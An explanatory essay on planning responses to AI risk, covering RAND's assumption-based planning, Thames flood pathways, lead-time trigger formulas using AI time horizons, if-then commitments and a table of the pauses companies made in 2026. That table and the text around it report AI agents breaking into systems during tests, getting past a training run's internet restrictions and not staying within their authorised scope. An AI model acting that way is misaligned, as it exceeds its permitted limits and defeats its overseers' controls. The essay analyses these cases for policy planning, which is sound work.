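Even a sound indicator is of little use if nobody has decided what to do when it moves. Planners in other fields use two methods for deciding in advance. In assumption-based planning, which comes from RAND, they start with an existing plan and look for what could make it fail. With adaptive policy pathways, water managers set out several possible courses of action and the points at which to switch between them.

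### Assumption-based planning

Dewar and colleagues developed the method while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Army planners had been extrapolating trends into a single most likely future, which became hard to defend once the Soviet bloc collapsed. The method has five steps:

1. *Find the important assumptions.* An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly should it prove false. "We will fight alongside allies" did not count, because the Army would have operated in much the same way without them. "Our long-range weapons will be effective" did.
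2. *Find the vulnerable ones.* These could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers. Planners ask what could happen, not what probably will.
3. *Set signposts.* Each should be unambiguous and hard to fake.
4. *Choose shaping actions.* These make an assumption less likely to fail, or more likely if the planners would welcome its failure.
5. *Choose hedging actions.* These prepare the organisation for failure. Moving a picnic's barbecue under the eaves doesn't stop the rain, but it saves the food.

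The first step is hard because organisations leave many of their assumptions unstated. RAND researchers found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, eight of them implicit. Among the examples they published, only the implicit ones were arguably important.

For the second step, 16 experts imagined waking after 30 years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army should now be doing. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter, without anyone having to predict them. An official with a ten-year AI strategy could do the same exercise in an afternoon.

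Dewar and colleagues also describe how Shell used signposts when considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform. The investment relied on gas prices staying high, which depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners reasoned that a reforming Soviet government could end the limit, and they identified people who might lead the reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell hedged by cutting the cost of the platform and by not buying oil fields at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, it bought reserves at half the earlier price. The story comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's scenarios, so it may overstate how well the method worked.

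Nobody has shown in a controlled comparison that the method leads to better plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful.

### A hospital plan, worked through

Suppose a health ministry gives its hospitals 18 months to replace old computers that they can no longer patch. The plan assumes that attackers won't have the best hacking models during that time, because the companies that make them restrict access. If that assumption is false, the ministry needs a different plan.

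It is also vulnerable, because Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre estimates that downloadable models trail the best ones by only four to six months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, judges that well-resourced, state-backed groups could also steal a copy of a restricted model.

One signpost would be a downloadable model solving a private hacking test that only restricted models had solved before. Another would be a theft, but only if the developer or an intelligence agency confirms it, because a rumour could be false or planted.

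The ministry could press its government to help developers protect their models, which would be a shaping action. Its hedging actions would prepare hospitals for attackers who already have such a model. To decide which of these actions can wait, Dewar and colleagues ask whether planners will get a warning and whether it will come early enough to complete the action. If no warning will come, they ask whether the organisation could still act quickly enough after the assumption fails.

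| Action | Time it takes | Likely warning | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the old computers | 18 months | 4 to 6 months | Now |
| Install equipment that isolates them from the internet | 3 months | 4 to 6 months for a downloadable model; perhaps none for a theft | Now |
| Disconnect them | 1 day | None needed | When a signpost appears |

The ministry can leave only the last action until later, and only if hospitals have practised working without the computers.

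A hedge can also undermine a shaping action. For example, a person facing a wild animal should stand firm and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may invite an attack. IFP recommends both tighter controls on China's access to chips and joint safety guidelines with China, which carries a similar risk. It argues that a longer American lead would provide time and leverage, but the Chinese government could see the controls as a reason not to cooperate.

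### Pathways on the Thames

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described adaptive policy pathways in 2013. In this approach, every measure has a *tipping point*, the conditions under which it stops meeting its objective. Planners work out which measures would still be available after each tipping point and draw them like a metro map. They then choose a first step that keeps good routes open.

The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, which protects London and the estuary from tidal flooding. After the floods of 1953, planning and building the Thames Barrier and related defences took 30 years. GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024) puts the lead time for another major change at 20 to 30 years, so if planners waited until the Barrier was failing, London would be exposed to flooding for decades.

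*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) describes one of the plan's indicators, how often the Barrier closes, which increases as the sea rises. Above about 70 closures a year, the Barrier would become less reliable. To stay below that limit, the designers planned to raise the river walls upstream by half a metre, later raise them by another half metre, and eventually build a new barrage.

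For each step they calculated a *decision point*, the date when the indicator was forecast to reach its threshold minus the time needed to plan and build the response. Because the forecast was uncertain, they counted back from the earliest plausible date, not the most likely one.

If the sea rises much faster than expected, planners can switch to another option, such as storing floodwater or building a new barrier sooner. To keep these options available, they have to reserve land and lay foundations strong enough for higher walls. A new port could limit their options, because ships would need a clear passage.

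The plan has already had to adapt. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* reports that its ten-year review, published in 2021, confirmed that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over recent decades. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project*, upgrades will take significantly longer than expected, and some defences need raising earlier. Both changes bring decision points forward, so planners need to monitor their own lead times as well as sea levels.

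### How early to set the trigger

The *lead-time rule* works backwards from a limit. For an indicator that rises by a steady amount, planners subtract the rise they expect during the response, as in the earlier example of an alert threshold for hacking tests. If walls must be higher once the sea has risen 50 cm, the sea rises 0.5 cm a year, and the work takes 30 years, the trigger is 35 cm. AI time horizons grow by a steady multiple, so the rule becomes

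trigger = limit / 2^(time needed to respond / doubling time)

Sarma and colleagues would reassess plans that assume slow progress once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. Suppose a government sets its threshold at a 50% time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks, and needs 12 months to set up an inspection regime. The last column shows what happens if officials also spend two months deciding whether to start.

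| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Trigger | Trigger with two months' deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | 9 hours | 6 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 20 hours | 14 hours |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 49 hours | 40 hours |

IFP cites METR's January 2026 update for a doubling time of roughly seven months, but the same update gave 89 days for models released since 2024. A careful reader could therefore set a trigger at 49 hours using the first figure or 9 hours using the second. The government should allow for the fastest plausible growth, as the Thames planners did.

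The triggers of 20 and 49 hours are both above 16 hours, the longest horizon METR could measure reliably in May 2026. The government could use 16 hours as its trigger instead. If horizons double every four months, the response would start only about five weeks earlier than with a 20-hour trigger. If they double every seven months, it would start about 11 months earlier than necessary. METR estimated in May that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, so the response would already have been due.

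A shorter response time would also let the government wait for better evidence before doing anything disruptive. If it drafted the law and hired inspectors in advance, reducing the remaining work from 12 months to six, the trigger at a four-month doubling time would rise from 20 hours to 57.

### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* ties an AI capability to a response, as when a company promises that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, then the company will not release it without certain safeguards. American and Chinese companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

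Conditional commitments allow people who disagree about the future to agree on a policy. IFP argues that people disagree about slowing automated AI research partly because they make different predictions about how much it will speed up progress. Someone who thinks a dangerous acceleration is impossible should expect to lose little by agreeing to a response that applies only if one happens.

The weakness of a company's promise is that the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's scaling policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk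 reports.

The argument for the change is serious. A company that is two months ahead and pauses for three ends up a month behind, and a less careful rival may then set the pace. The old pledge assumed that one company pausing while others continued would make the world safer, an assumption that was both important and vulnerable in the RAND sense. But leading companies are most likely to need a pause when they are racing closely, which is when the new condition releases Anthropic from pausing. The condition is also hard to check, because a company's lead depends partly on its rivals' unreleased models.

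### Conditional pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The letter didn't say what pacing would involve. In August, IFP proposed a conditional version, in which analysts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for them. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move researchers and computing power into safety research, protection against attacks, or new uses for existing AI.

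IFP gives some example thresholds. One is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption such as RSA. Another is a misalignment incident, or a series of them, causing more than a set amount of harm within a given period. The first could give warning before anyone is harmed, but the second is crossed only after harm has occurred.

IFP does not think present evidence justifies pacing, but it wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, to write the guidelines now, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. It prefers measures that would be worth having even if automated research turned out to be harmless, and most of its 23 recommendations are of this kind.

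The proposal leaves room for discretion. Crossing a threshold would "trigger consideration" of moving resources, and the guidelines "needn't be followed to the letter". IFP thinks their main value is in making government and industry plan for the day after an explosion in capabilities. It does not say how long they could spend considering a move. At a four-month doubling time, time horizons would nearly triple during six months of discussion.

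### What prompted the pauses of 2026

AI companies restricted or paused their own work several times in 2026.

| Date | What the company did | What came before it | Indicator or incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls | Evidence that Astra might be Critical in hacking | Indicator |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of post-training | The Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra | Both |
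| 31 August | Anthropic reported halting outside hacking tests and pausing riskier training for several weeks | Claude models' break-ins during tests | Incident |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent getting past a training run's internet restrictions | Incident |
| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's public release | Tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Indicator |

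The dates and actions come from the companies' own posts and from news reports, including Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) and *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The last column is a judgement, since a company may have reasons it doesn't publish. Accounts differ on what caused the September pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) gives the cause shown in the table, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents probing government websites over the summer.

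Even the two pauses that followed indicators were probably connected to the incidents. OpenAI restricted Astra 18 days after concluding that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra looked for the same kind of behaviour that had caused trouble in July and September. The incidents may have made the company look harder at these indicators and take bad results more seriously.

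The restrictions of 7 August came closest to a working if-then commitment. OpenAI had defined the Critical level beforehand, and it acted on the possibility that Astra had reached that level, without waiting for proof. For the September pause, OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it published no condition that outsiders could use to check whether it resumed too soon. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI research would avoid this problem, because work would stop until the people responsible passed a test.

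### Trip wires or judgement

Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic trip wires because capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They note that AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, but no single milestone has dramatically changed policy.

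This record is weak evidence against trip wires, because most of those milestones had no planned response. Anthropic's pledge is a better test because it did include a response, and the company dropped it. This supports RAND's view that people can't foresee the circumstances in which a commitment will apply. It also supports the case for binding commitments, since the pledge failed partly because nobody outside Anthropic could enforce it.

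The case for binding rules is that the people deciding whether to stop a project often have the most to lose from stopping it. A commitment made before they know how much money is at stake can keep them from rationalizing a decision to continue. Agreeing on the response in advance also saves time. In the worked example, allowing two months for deliberation lowered the trigger from 20 hours to 14, so officials who had already agreed on the response could wait longer before acting. Rivals can also plan around a firm rule, and may accept limits that they know will apply to everyone.

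But a firm rule can rely on the wrong measurement. If a government had promised in 2025 to halt training when a model solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, it would have had to do so in September 2026, even though that score is weak evidence of whether a model can be trusted with a company's computers. Automatic responses also give companies a reason to dispute the measurement.

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans. Waiting to reassess until AI can complete a project lasting several weeks would be too late for a response that takes a year to build. They recognise this problem in economic policy, where they would expand unemployment support only once AI was displacing workers but want governments to build the capacity to do so years earlier.

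A sensible compromise is to make minor, reversible responses automatic and to decide on major ones case by case, by a deadline. For example, when a threshold is crossed, a company might immediately have to monitor its agents in real time and notify a regulator. The regulator would then have 30 days to decide whether training should stop, and would have to publish its reasons.

Such a rule also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Under the government testing bill introduced in Congress in November, a developer could release its model if the government was late. That protects companies from a slow agency, but it gives them little reason to help the agency finish on time. If the restriction stayed in place until the regulator decided, companies would want a quick decision, but an understaffed or hostile agency could block a harmless model indefinitely. A restriction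 that expired after a second fixed period would limit both risks.
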